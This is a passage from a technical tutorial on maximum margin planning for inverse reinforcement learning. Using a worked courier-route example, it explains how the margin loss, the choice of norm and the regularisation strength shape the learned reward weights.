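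c(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ ( max over π of [w·μᵢ(π) + ℓᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢ(expert) )^q + (λ/2)‖w‖².

In this objective, a large λ means cheap slack and a strong pull towards small weights, which can also change their direction.

The quantity in the large brackets is an upper bound on the loss of the path the planner will choose. If the planner chooses π under w, then w·μ(π) is at least w·μ(expert). The loss of π is therefore at most w·μ(π) + ℓ(π) − w·μ(expert), which is at most the bracketed quantity. So minimising the hinge form keeps planned paths close to the teacher's, whether or not the learned weights match the teacher's.

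### Learning by repeated planning

The hinge form is convex, but it has kinks wherever two policies tie for the maximum, and it has no gradient at a kink. Ratliff and colleagues used a subgradient instead, meaning any vector g for which c(w′) ≥ c(w) + g·(w′ − w) for every w′. With q = 1 and every βᵢ = 1, the algorithm starts from w = 0 and repeats these steps:

1. On each map, compute the reward of every state and action under w, and add its margin loss.
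2. Run the planner on these augmented rewards and record the feature totals of the plan.
3. Subtract the expert's feature totals from the plan's, average over the maps and add λw. The result is g.
4. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size.

The update raises the weight of features that the expert collects more of than the plan does, and lowers the weight of those the expert collects less of. Some planners need positive costs, so for them a further step moves w to the nearest weights that make the costs positive.

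Adding the loss in step 1 makes the wrong states more attractive during training. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues compare this to a handicap. If the expert's path wins despite the handicap, it will win more clearly without it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the same procedure in terms of costs, so the algorithm subtracts the loss and looks for the lowest-cost path. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) derives MMP as a special case of a method for road networks.

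The learning algorithm uses only the planner's output, so it can work with any fast planner. This is its main practical advantage over the quadratic program, which encodes the planning problem in its constraints.

The courier example uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, with a loss of 1 for each of A and B. A and B tie at the first step, so the planner may return either; we assume it returns A.

| Step | w before | E | A, with loss | B, with loss | Plan | w after |
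| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | A | (0.3, −0.1) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 | B | (0.185, 0.105) |
| 3 | (0.185, 0.105) | 1.055 | 1.605 | 2.03 | B | (0.076, 0.300) |

In step 1, the plan's totals minus the expert's are (1, 4) − (4, 3) = (−3, 1), and λw is zero. Subtracting a tenth of this from the weights gives (0.3, −0.1). In step 2, the difference is (5, 1) − (4, 3) = (1, −2). Adding λw = (0.15, −0.05) gives g = (1.15, −2.05), and subtracting a tenth of g gives new weights of (0.185, 0.105).

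Those weights already make E the best route, with a score of 1.055 against 1.03 for B. But the lead of 0.025 is far short of the required 1, so the algorithm continues. Step 3 overshoots and makes A the best route. The objective goes from 1 to 1.53, then to 0.99 and 1.10. Such rises are normal for the subgradient method because the step sizes are fixed in advance. The objective's minimum is 0.25, at (0.6, 0.8).

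### The margin loss changes the estimate

Setting both losses to 1 was arbitrary. The table shows the program's solutions for three choices of loss, all from the same walk along E. With λ = 0.5, none of them uses any slack.

| Required margin over A, B | Weights (shade, quiet) | Angle from w* | Error at length 1 | Best route if E closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 16° | 0.28 | A and B tie |
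| 1, 2 | (0.8, 1.4) | 23° | 0.41 | A |
| 2, 1 | (1, 1) | 8° | 0.14 | B |

The last column follows from the losses. In each solution, E outscores A and B by exactly the required margins, so A's score is E's score minus ℓ(A), and B's is E's score minus ℓ(B). The estimate therefore ranks A and B by the losses the designer gave them. The courier would really switch to B, but the planner does so only when the designer has given B the smaller loss.

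A designer can affect the ranking without meaning to. Suppose ℓ is proportional to the number of blocks that a route doesn't share with E. If A shares two of its six blocks with E and B shares four, their losses are in the ratio 2 to 1 and the weights point along (1, 1). If A shares three and B shares none, the ratio is 1 to 2 and the weights point along (0.8, 1.4). The feature totals and the courier's tastes are the same in both cases, with only the street plan changed.

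Under w*, E beats A by 1.8 and B by 0.4. The method would recover the right direction only if the loss for A were 4.5 times the loss for B, and a designer who knew that ratio would already know a good deal about w*. A real map has many more paths than features, so only a few rivals will be exactly at the required margin, and the loss affects the estimate mainly through those.

The margin loss is needed to exclude the zero reward. If ℓ = 0 for every policy, w = 0 has no shortfall and no length, so it minimises the objective. The loss also sets the scale of the weights. As long as the program needs no slack, doubling every loss doubles the weights. The size of ŵ therefore doesn't indicate how strong the expert's preferences are.

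### What the theorems guarantee

For a constant step size α of at most 1/λ, Ratliff and colleagues show that after t steps

‖w_t − w_min‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w_min‖² + αG²/λ,

where w_min is the minimiser of the objective and G is the greatest length of a subgradient in the region around it. The first term shrinks by a constant factor at every step, which is what optimisation researchers call linear convergence. The second term doesn't shrink at all, so the theorem only brings the weights to within a distance of G√(α/λ) of the minimum.

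In the courier example, the first term falls by 5% per step. G is at least 3, so the guaranteed region has a radius of at least 1.3, which is larger than the length of w_min, 1. The actual run does better than this but never settles. After 20 steps the weights are (0.52, 0.98), which is 25 degrees from w*. After 23 steps they are (0.92, 0.84), only 5 degrees away, so stopping then would give a better estimate, but only by luck.

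A smaller constant step shrinks the region around the minimum but slows the approach to it. Steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t do reach the minimum, at a slower than linear rate. The slower schedule is worth using for anyone who wants to interpret the weights and not just plan with them, because it removes a source of error unrelated to the expert.

Another theorem covers online learning, where maps arrive one at a time. In each round the learner plans a path with its current weights and then sees the correct one. Assume that the features in every state have length at most 1 and that some fixed weight vector u would have met every required margin. The total loss of the planned paths over n rounds is then at most

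(1/λ)(1 + ln n) + nλ‖u‖².

The paper recommends λ = √(1 + ln n) / (‖u‖√n), which makes the two terms equal. Their sum is 2‖u‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The published bound omits the factor of 2, as does the version in a follow-up by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*. This error halves the bound but doesn't change its growth rate. With ‖u‖ = 1, the corrected bound is about 47 for 100 maps and 639 for 10,000, so the bound on average loss per map falls from 0.47 to 0.06. Choosing this λ requires knowing n and ‖u‖ in advance.

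The follow-up also removes the assumption that a perfect u exists, by adding u's own shortfalls to the bound. For maps drawn independently from the same distribution, it also bounds the expected loss on a new map, but only for the average of the weights over the whole run. Ratliff and colleagues find that approximate subgradients raise the bound on long-run average loss by a constant factor, but they note that an approximate planner doesn't produce quite the kind of subgradient this result needs.

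Both loss bounds concern how closely planned paths match the teacher's. The convergence theorem concerns weights, but w_min minimises an objective that includes the designer's ℓ and λ. If the courier's observer reached w_min exactly, it would still estimate the weights as (0.6, 0.8).

### Satellite images and laser scans

Ratliff and colleagues tested the batch algorithm on two-dimensional maps, where a path can go from each cell to any of its eight neighbours. They planned with A*, a standard algorithm for finding optimal paths. They penalised squared slack and corrected for path length.

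One experiment used colour satellite imagery. To make the features, the researchers sorted the image into five colour classes and added smoothed copies, so that each cell's features also reflected what was nearby. They trained the system on a single path that followed a road, and separately on a single path that kept to the trees. On a different region of the map, the first set of weights produced a path along the road and the second a path under cover. The published pictures of one training and test pair, which have no accompanying score, show that one example can be enough to make the planner behave recognisably differently, but they don't show how often that happens.

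The other experiment used laser range readings from a helicopter sweep. The features were means and standard deviations of elevation, reflectance, colour and local shape, again with smoothed copies. On test regions the learned paths often matched the teacher's. Where they didn't, they still avoided buildings and grass and kept to roads. This judgement is again based on typical pictures, but here the researchers also plotted the loss on held-out data and compared MMP with two alternatives.

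One alternative was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move from the current cell's features and the distance and direction to the goal. It predicted 70% to 85% of moves correctly, but its paths were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85% accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right only 4% of the time.

In the other alternative to MMP, a trainer labelled regions as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from the labels. The trainer knew how the planner worked, could adjust the labels after seeing results, and had already seen MMP's learned cost maps. The resulting map looked right, but its paths were significantly worse than MMP's. So costs that look sensible to an expert can still produce bad plans, because a path depends on the relative sizes of hundreds of costs. The next-move classifier had a much larger loss than either MMP or the regression.

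In both experiments, the teacher supplied paths but no weights, so there was no known true reward to compare ŵ with, and the results don't measure estimation error.

### A method for copying behaviour

Ratliff and colleagues describe MMP as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function", and they don't claim to recover the expert's reward. The MDP gives the predictions their structure, and the weights are chosen to make the planner's output resemble the expert's. They compare the difference between MMP and feature matching to the difference between discriminative models, which only need to predict the right answer, and generative models, which describe how the data arose. MMP doesn't need feature matching's assumption that the expert acts nearly optimally in the MDP.

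A good fit is therefore also weak evidence about the expert's motives. Ratliff and colleagues list ways to add prior knowledge, such as requiring one kind of ground to cost at least twice as much as another, or marking certain actions as bad in the loss function. This knowledge can improve plans when it is right, but it also makes the weights depend more on what the designer already believed.

Later versions replaced the weighted sum with a non-linear cost. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues introduced MMPBoost in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. It trains a classifier to tell places on the planner's path from places on the teacher's, adds the classifier's output as a new feature, and repeats. Given only a greyscale image and five blurred copies, linear MMP planned almost straight lines, while MMPBoost's first learned feature was largely a road detector. On 301 examples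 of human driving, MMPBoost soon had a lower loss than a system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the classifiers are limited to the two paths and ignore the rest of the map. A simpler successor, LEARCH, adjusts the logarithm of the cost, which keeps costs positive and lets them vary over a much wider range. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues report a loss of 0.551 on held-out paths, against 0.675 for a hand-tuned cost map of the same 60 square kilometres. They also report more than 600 km of monitored driving by Crusher, a six-wheeled robot. Learned costs are still used for driving, and *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) trains them to rank the paths that a car could take. These gains were in planning, and a non-linear cost often leaves no short list of weights to interpret.

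### When to choose maximum margin planning

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents apprenticeship learning and MMP together as popular IRL methods. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning is the better choice when there is a single environment, the expert is close to optimal, the features capture the reward, and the aim is to perform as well as the expert. Its guarantee then holds for every reward that is linear in the features, and the user doesn't have to design a margin loss. However, it may return a mixture of policies that behave quite unlike the expert, as when the courier's apprentice alternated between A and B and never walked E.

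MMP is the better choice when the demonstrations come from several maps, when the weights must work on new maps, or when a robot needs one predictable plan. It needs a fast planner and a loss that reflects which mistakes matter. Slack lets it learn from demonstrations that no weights can fully explain, although a teacher's consistently inefficient paths can distort the learned costs.

MMP has one clear advantage for an observer who wants the weights themselves, which is that its objective has a single minimiser once ℓ and λ are fixed. The weights from Abbeel and Ng's loop, by contrast, depend on the starting policy and on when the loop stops. With MMP, the observer can change ℓ, solve again and measure how much the weights change. For the courier, swapping the required margins from (1, 2) to (2, 1) rotates the weight vector by 15 degrees and reverses the ranking of A and B, so the single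 walk along E isn't enough to conclude which of the two the courier prefers.

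## Choosing the norm and the strength of regularisation

Besides the margin loss, a user of MMP has to choose a norm to measure the size of the weights and a strength λ for the penalty on that size. For their robot experiments, Ratliff and colleagues say only that they "used reasonable values for regularization". Omitting the values does little harm when the goal is a good path, because anyone can compare the path with the teacher's. It matters more to an observer who wants the weights, because both choices can turn the estimate away from w*.

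### Three jobs for one penalty

A penalty on the weights fixes their scale, which behaviour does not determine. It also selects one weight vector when many fit the demonstrations equally well. Finally, it reduces the effect of noise by penalising large weights when only a small difference in the records supports them.

Ng and Russell's linear program uses the cap r_max to fix the reward's scale and an L1 term to select among candidate rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present the two as answers to different problems. A plot from the 2000 paper, reproduced in The Gradient, shows the recovered reward getting simpler as λ, the weight on the L1 term, grows. Abbeel and Ng's cap on the L2 norm fixes the scale and helps to select a direction, but it doesn't damp noise, because their quadratic program scales w to length 1 however small the difference in feature expectations it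 is based on.

MMP's hinge form uses the single term (λ/2)‖w‖² to damp noise, set the scale of the weights and select their direction. Raising λ to damp noise may therefore also shrink the weights and change their direction.

### Norms and the units of the features

Rescaling a feature can change the direction of the recovered weights even when the expert's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an expert's feature totals exceed those of a single rival by (3, 1), and the required margin is 1. The shortest weight vector that achieves this margin is (3, 1)/10 = (0.3, 0.1). If feature 2 is now measured in millimetres instead of centimetres, the difference becomes (3, 10) and the shortest weight vector becomes (3, 10)/109. Multiplying the second weight by 10 converts the vector back to the original units and gives (3, 100)/109, or about (0.03, 0.92), which is about 70 degrees away from the first solution.

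The factor of 10 affects feature 2's weight twice. Larger feature values let a smaller weight reach the margin, so the penalty favours using feature 2, and converting back to the original units then multiplies its weight by 10. In general, multiplying each feature j by sⱼ changes the penalty, in the original units, from Σ wⱼ² to Σ wⱼ²/sⱼ².

Other norms have the same weakness. The table includes the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. All estimates are in the original units.

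| Norm | Estimate | Estimate after multiplying feature 2 by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | (0.30, 0.10) | (0.03, 0.92) |
| L1 | (0.33, 0) | (0, 1) |
| L∞ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.08, 0.77) |

Each of the six vectors gives the expert a margin of 1, apart from rounding, so they all fit the demonstration equally well. The L1 norm puts all the weight on whichever feature has the larger difference. This helps if the expert cares about only a few features, but is a mistake otherwise.

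In *Inverse Optimization*, a review of methods that infer objectives from decisions, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) point out that the L1 and L∞ norms lead to linear programs when the expert's own problem is linear. The L2 norm needs a quadratic program, but its estimate is less sensitive to small changes in the data. For example, if the recorded difference moves from (3, 2.9) to (3, 3.1), the L2 estimate turns by 2 degrees, while the L1 estimate jumps from (0.33, 0) to (0, 0.32).

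The courier example shows none of these effects, because two rivals sit exactly at the required margin and there are only two weights. Solving 3w₁ − w₂ = 1 and −w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and any other vector that meets both margins has two larger entries. L1, L2 and L∞ therefore all select (0.6, 0.8), in any units. The norm does matter in the first round of the courier's run, when route A is the only rival. The L2 cap gave (0.95, −0.32), which includes a spurious dislike of quiet, while an L1 cap would have given (1, 0). Abbeel and Ng state their theory for true weights with an L1 norm of at most 1, which keeps the rewards between −1 and 1, but they run the algorithm with an L2 cap.

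Most real problems have more features than binding rivals, so the demonstrations don't fully determine the weights, and the norm determines the rest. If the observer adds the number of blocks walked as a third feature, L2 regularisation gives it a weight of exactly zero, because any other value lengthens the vector without improving a margin. If the shaded blocks are exactly the quiet ones, L2 splits the weight equally between the two features, while L1 treats every split into non-negative parts as equally good. Both the zero and the equal split come from the penalty, so they aren't evidence that the demonstrator is indifferent to distance or cares equally about shade and quiet.

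Neu and Szepesvári argue that units also affect Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee. Suppose the expert's totals are 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, and an apprentice matches the expert on feature 2 but falls short by ε = 0.1 on feature 1. If both true weights are 1, the expert's value is 1 and the apprentice's is 0.9. If one unit of feature 1 instead matters 100 times as much as one unit of feature 2, the expert's value is still 1 but the apprentice's is 1 − 100 × 0.1 = −9. The guarantee still holds, because it assumes true weights of length at most 1. When the weights are scaled down to that length, the loss is about 0.1, but the expert's value is only about 0.01.

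A common remedy is to divide each feature by its typical spread across plans before fitting, so that the estimate doesn't depend on whether someone recorded distances in metres or feet. But this assumes that a typical difference in one feature matters about as much as a typical difference in another, which would be a poor assumption for collisions and lane position. An observer can also rescale one feature, fit again and convert its weight back to the original units. If the weight changes much, the demonstrations haven't determined it.

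### What a larger λ buys

Noise distorts the weights most when the real difference is small. For example, suppose there is one feature, the required margin is 1, and a rival's true total equals the expert's, but a recording error makes the expert's total look 0.1 higher. Without slack, reaching the margin takes a weight of 10, and an equal error in the other direction would make it −10. With the hinge objective, the best weight for a recorded difference d is d/λ or 1/d, whichever is closer to zero. At λ = 0.5, the weight produced by the error falls from 10 to 0.2. A real difference of 3 still gets a weight of 0.33, the same as without slack, because that weight shrinks only when λ exceeds 9.

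The same trade-off holds for any number of features and examples. Write the hinge objective, with the plain slack penalty, as

c(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where rᵢ(w) is the shortfall on example i. Suppose that each rᵢ has slope at most L, so that moving w by a distance d changes rᵢ by at most Ld. A subgradient of rᵢ is the plan's feature totals minus the expert's, so L can be the largest distance between the expert's totals and those of any other plan. For the courier, that is the distance from E to A, √10 ≈ 3.16.

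At the minimum ŵ, the penalty's pull towards zero balances the pull of the examples. Some average g of the examples' subgradients therefore satisfies g + λŵ = 0. Since g is no longer than L,

‖ŵ‖ ≤ L/λ.

To see how much a single example can matter, replace one of the n examples, and call the new objective c′ and its minimum ŵ′. Ratliff and colleagues note that the penalty makes such objectives strongly convex, which means that they rise at least as fast as a parabola on either side of the minimum:

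c(ŵ′) ≥ c(ŵ) + (λ/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖² and c′(ŵ) ≥ c′(ŵ′) + (λ/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖².

Adding the two inequalities cancels everything that c and c′ share and leaves only the old and new versions of the replaced example. Each of these changes by at most L‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖ between the two minima, and each carries a factor of 1/n. So

λ‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖² ≤ (2L/n)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖, and therefore ‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖ ≤ 2L/(λn).

With 100 maps and the courier's L, one unusual map can move the estimate by at most 0.13 when λ = 0.5, and by at most 1.3 when λ = 0.05. For weights of length around 1, only the bound at λ = 0.5 is small enough to be useful. The L1 norm has no such bound because it isn't strongly convex, which is why the estimate could jump from (0.33, 0) to (0, 0.32).

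Users who care only about predictions often choose a λ far too small for the bound to be useful. For a handwriting-recognition task, Ratliff and colleagues set λ = 1/(200n), which makes the bound 400L regardless of the number of examples, n. With 600 training examples, their linear model had an average error of 0.20, statistically equivalent to a previously published result. The weights may still have been stable, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

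### What a larger λ costs

Regularisation makes the estimate more stable, but it can also shrink the weights and leave the required margins unmet. For the courier with required margins of 1, the estimate stays at (0.6, 0.8) for every λ up to 1 and is (0.6, 0.8)/λ beyond that. At λ = 2 it is (0.3, 0.4), and E beats each rival by only 0.5, so the slack is 0.5. With an L1 penalty λ‖w‖₁ in place of the L2 one, the estimate stays at (0.6, 0.8) until λ reaches 0.71 and then drops straight to zero. With the L2 penalty and squared slack, as in the robot experiments, the estimate shrinks as soon as λ is above zero, because a small slack adds almost nothing to the objective. The estimate is then (0.6, 0.8) × 2/(2 + λ), which already has a length of 0.8 at λ = 0.5.

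Shrinkage changes the direction of the estimate when the losses are unequal. It looks harmless when they are equal because the direction stays the same. The table gives the estimate and its angle from w* for three choices of required margin, again with plain slack and L2.

| λ | Margins 1, 1 over A, B | Margins 1, 2 | Margins 2, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | (0.60, 0.80), 16° | (0.80, 1.40), 23° | (1.00, 1.00), 8° |
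| 1 | (0.60, 0.80), 16° | (0.44, 0.92), 28° | (0.76, 0.68), 5° |
| 2 | (0.30, 0.40), 16° | (0.14, 0.52), 38° | (0.46, 0.28), 6° |
| 5 | (0.12, 0.16), 16° | (−0.04, 0.28), 61° | (0.28, 0.04), 29° |

When the penalty is strong, the program doesn't meet both margins and prioritises the larger one. With margins of 1 for A and 2 for B, the larger is the margin over B, which has more shade than E, so the weight on shade falls and eventually turns negative. Above λ = 1.67 the estimate is outside the feasible set and A scores higher than E. From λ = 10 the estimate is (−1, 2)/λ, which points in the direction of E − B and doesn't depend on route A.

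A very strong penalty has the same effect in larger problems. If each map has a single plan with the highest margin loss, the estimate ends up pointing along the average difference, across maps, between the expert's totals and that plan's totals. Increasing λ beyond that point shortens the vector without making its direction steadier.

### Adding up the margins

MMP's hinge form looks only at the rival with the largest shortfall. Another objective adds up the margins over all rivals and subtracts a penalty:

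maximise Σⱼ w·(μ_E − μⱼ) − λ‖w‖².

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (2020) uses a version of this to infer the penalties for mistakes made by an agent who decides when to stop gathering evidence. Its objective sums, over pairs of environments, how much better the agent's strategy for one environment does there than its strategy for the other. The paper describes this objective as following Abbeel and Ng, and Ratliff and colleagues, but the sum behaves quite differently from their smallest margin or largest shortfall.

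If D is the sum of the differences μ_E − μⱼ, the objective is w·D − λ‖w‖², and setting its gradient to zero gives ŵ = D/(2λ). For the courier, D = (3, −1) + (−1, 2) = (2, 1), so

ŵ = (2, 1)/(2λ).

This lies on the edge of the feasible set, where E ties with B. A large margin over A makes up for having no margin over B, whereas the hinge objective would penalise the tie.

The sum also depends on how many rivals of each kind are on the list. If a second street has the same totals as A, D becomes (5, 0). The estimate then puts no weight on quiet and predicts that the courier will take B. If the second street matches B instead, D becomes (1, 3), which is on the opposite edge of the feasible set, where E ties with A. Duplicates don't affect the hinge estimate.

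λ has no influence on the direction here, only on the length, but it has a large influence on the estimation error:

| λ | Estimate | Estimation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | (2.00, 1.00) | 1.26 |
| 1.14 | (0.88, 0.44) | 0.18 |
| 5 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.78 |

Plotted against λ, the error is U-shaped entirely because the length of the estimate changes. The estimate is too long at first, about right at λ = 1.14, and then too short. The curve does not show a balance between overfitting and underfitting, since the courier's totals contain no noise and the estimate's direction stays 10 degrees from w* throughout. An error measure that ignores length, such as the angle, would give a flat line.

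At its best, this estimate is closer to w* than the hinge estimate, whose error never falls below 0.28 with equal margins. It gets closer only because w* happens to lie near the edge that the sum selects.

In the stopping problem, the observer knows what each further observation costs the agent, so the scale isn't completely arbitrary. However, these known costs cancel when the sum runs over every ordered pair of environments, so λ alone sets the scale of the estimate unless the observer also imposes the feasibility inequalities. This holds both in the experiment that varied λ against known costs and in the courier example. The inequalities, or some other limit on the costs, are also necessary at λ = 0, where the sum alone generally has no maximum.

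### The penalty as a prior

In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any demonstrations. Multiplying the prior by a likelihood, which scores how well given weights account for the demonstrations, gives the posterior up to a constant. The weights that maximise the posterior are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Choi and Kim show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several IRL methods are MAP estimates with different priors and likelihoods. They list MMP without its loss function as having a Gaussian prior, and Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories as having a uniform one.

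The link to the L2 penalty takes one line. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ², the logarithm of the prior is −‖w‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. If each example contributes a factor exp(−βrᵢ(w)) to the likelihood, where β says how seriously to take a shortfall, the MAP estimate minimises

β Σᵢ rᵢ(w) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²).

Dividing by βn gives the hinge objective with λ = 1/(βnσ²), so a narrower prior means a larger λ. For a fixed prior, λ should be proportional to 1/n, and the handwriting setting of 1/(200n) follows this rule with βσ² = 200. Similarly, an L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

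Choi and Kim's result applies to the objective without its margin loss. That hinge objective is lowest when the weights are zero, so zero is the MAP estimate. With the loss included, exp(−βrᵢ) contains penalties that a designer chose, and it no longer describes how likely the expert is to act in any particular way. It is still sensible to think of the regularisation penalty as a prior, but the objective as a whole isn't a probability model of the expert.

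A prior can also be centred on a nonzero vector. Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising the distance from a prior belief w₀ about w, which changes the penalty to (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖². Chan and colleagues report that the most common objective in inverse optimisation is similarly to find the feasible vector closest to an earlier estimate. If the observer guesses that the courier cares only about shade, w₀ = (1, 0), the closest feasible vector in the L2 norm is (0.8, 0.4). A guess of (0, 1) gives (0.3, 0.9). A guess that is already feasible stays unchanged because it is consistent with the walk along E.

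Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, solve a Bayesian version of this problem for one reward per state. They combine a Gaussian prior with Ng and Russell's optimality inequalities to get a convex quadratic program. The prior mean has to be informative. If it is zero, the rewards fit the prior better the closer they get to zero, and only the strict inequalities in the program exclude zero itself.

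Choi and Kim prefer the MAP estimate to the posterior mean. In an example with five states in a row, they centred the prior on the true rewards, and the mean still fell outside the feasible set, while the MAP estimate produced the correct policy. The mean fell outside because their likelihood gives some probability to rewards under which the expert made mistakes. Averaging only feasible rewards would have kept the mean inside the set, because the set is convex.

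### Choosing λ without knowing w*

An observer who doesn't know w* can't plot the estimation error against λ. Nor can they compute the λ that Ratliff and colleagues recommend for online learning, because it depends on the length of another unknown vector. In practice, they have to choose λ based on predictions and stability.

To choose λ using held-out demonstrations, the observer divides the examples into, say, five groups, fits the weights to four and plans on the fifth. Repeating this with each group held out, for values of λ such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, gives an average margin loss for each value. The margin loss of the planned path is a better score than the hinge shortfall, which changes with the length of ŵ even when the path stays the same.

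This works badly if the demonstrations repeat each other. A courier who walks E every morning provides many examples of a single choice. With required margins of 1 and 1, weights fitted with any λ predict the held-out walks perfectly. With margins of 1 and 2, the test rules out values of λ above 1.67 but can't distinguish between the rest, which give estimates between 23 and 35 degrees from w*.

Holding out whole maps, or regions of a map as Ratliff and colleagues did, is a harder test. In the second neighbourhood, the courier chose a route with 4 shaded and 2 quiet blocks over one with 3 of each. Suppose the observer fits the weights to the first map, with margins of 2 and 1, and holds out the second. Up to λ = 0.71, the estimate is (1, 1) and the held-out routes tie. Above that, the estimate predicts the held-out choice correctly, and it still explains the walk along E up to λ = 2.5, so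 the test narrows λ to between 0.71 and 2.5.

Within that range the direction moves from 8 degrees on one side of w* to 10 degrees on the other, and matches w* at about λ = 1.46. The predictions are perfect throughout the range, so the observer can't use them to pick out 1.46. With margins of 1 and 1, no λ passes the test, because the direction (0.6, 0.8) always ranks the held-out routes in the wrong order. When every λ fails, the observer should check the margin loss, the features and their units.

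Resampling measures how stable the estimated weights are. The observer draws n maps at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and refits the weights, repeating this perhaps a hundred times. The observer should scale every estimate to length 1 before comparing them. Otherwise a huge λ looks best, because vectors close to zero are all close to each other. Resampling only detects errors that vary from sample to sample. If every map shows the same walk along E, every resample gives the same vector, and the observer sees no spread even though the estimate is 16 degrees off.

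Bayesian methods can also choose the width of the prior by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over rewards drawn from the prior. This is lower when a very wide prior puts probability on rewards that don't fit the behaviour, or when a very narrow one excludes rewards that do. Qiao and Beling use the marginal likelihood to set the parameters of a more flexible model that allows for noise in the observed preferences. Without noise, the likelihood is 1 inside the feasible set and 0 outside. A zero-mean Gaussian of any width then puts one eighth of its probability in the courier's 45-degree cone, so the marginal likelihood can't distinguish between widths. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2015) later proposed a hierarchical framework that also models the expert's sub-optimal behaviour.

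An observer who wants the weights can reasonably fix the units of the features, discard any λ that gives poor predictions on held-out maps, and then compare the directions of the weight vectors that the remaining values give. If those directions differ in which feature matters more, it is more honest to report the range of directions, because choosing the λ with a slightly lower held-out loss would hide the difference.

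### Good predictions from inaccurate weights

Held-out performance can't settle the matter because a planner uses the weights only to rank paths. Any vector that puts the right path first gets a perfect score. Choi and Kim's experiments show how far apart the two kinds of accuracy can be. They used gridworlds with a separate weight for each region, drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution, and gave every method ten trajectories of 50 steps. They measured the distance ‖ŵ − w*‖, without dividing by the length of w*, and the value loss, which is the true reward lost by acting on ŵ instead of w*. These are the average results for a 32 by 32 grid with 1,024 weights:

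| Method | Distance from w* | Value loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMP | 3.17 | 8.87 |
| MAP, Gaussian prior | 3.17 | 0.87 |
| MAP, uniform prior | 18.21 | 2.17 |

The two MAP rows use the same likelihood, which makes better actions more probable. MMP and MAP with the Gaussian prior were equally far from the true weights w*, but MMP lost ten times as much reward. MAP with the uniform prior was nearly six times as far from w* as MMP but lost a quarter as much reward. Choi and Kim attribute MMP's poor performance to the small amount of training data.

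Scale probably explains much of this. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1, which would make a vector of 1,024 weights about 10 long. If 0.1 was instead the standard deviation, the length would be about 3.2. An estimate of all zeros would have an error equal to that length, which is almost exactly MMP's error. The same calculation comes within about 5% of MMP's error in five of the six settings they tested, so MMP's apparent accuracy may be little more than shrinkage towards zero. A vector of 1,024 weights spread evenly between −1 and 1 would be about 18.5 long, close to the error under the uniform prior. An observer choosing by held-out reward would pick the uniform prior over MMP, but neither column of the table shows which came closer to the direction of w*.

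## Imperfect experts and limited data

So far the courier has taken route E every time, and the observer has known exactly what each route offers. Real demonstrators vary in their choices, and an observer often has to estimate the effects of actions from records.

### A courier who sometimes takes B

Suppose the courier takes E with probability p and B otherwise. The weights (2, 1) make both walks optimal by giving them equal scores, but no weights can make each walk score higher than the other by a required margin. If the courier also sometimes takes A, zero is the only weight vector that makes every walk optimal. MMP still returns an answer because it allows slack, with a penalty.

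To find that answer, treat each walk as a training example that must beat each other route by 1, and write s for E's lead over B. For s between −1 and 1, a walk along E falls short by 1 − s and a walk along B by 1 + s, as long as E also beats A by at least 1. The average shortfall is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2p)s.

When p is above one half, this falls as s rises towards 1. Past 1, the walks along E have no shortfall, while the shortfall on the walks along B keeps growing, so the minimum is at exactly s = 1, whether the courier takes E on 51% of days or 99%. With λ near 0, the estimate is (0.6, 0.8), the same as for a courier who never takes B.

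A softmax model uses the frequencies by assuming that the probability of a route is proportional to exp(w·μ). The odds of E against B are then eˢ, so the most likely value of the lead s is ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Share of walks along E | Lead of E over B, hinge | Lead of E over B, softmax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.10 |
| 95% | 1 | 2.94 |

The margin estimate thus discards the strength of the preference. The courier never takes A, so under the softmax model the likelihood keeps increasing as E's reward rises further above A's, and the weights grow without limit in the direction (2, 1). A small penalty on the weights, or a few observed walks along A, keeps them finite.

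The margin estimate is also unstable near an even split. If B has a slight majority, the minimum moves to s = −1, and the shortest weights that reach it are (0.2, −0.4), which imply that the courier dislikes quiet. With p = 0.55 and only ten recorded walks, B has the majority about a quarter of the time. If four of the ten walks follow E instead of six, the hinge lead changes from 1 to −1, but the softmax lead changes only from 0.41 to −0.41.

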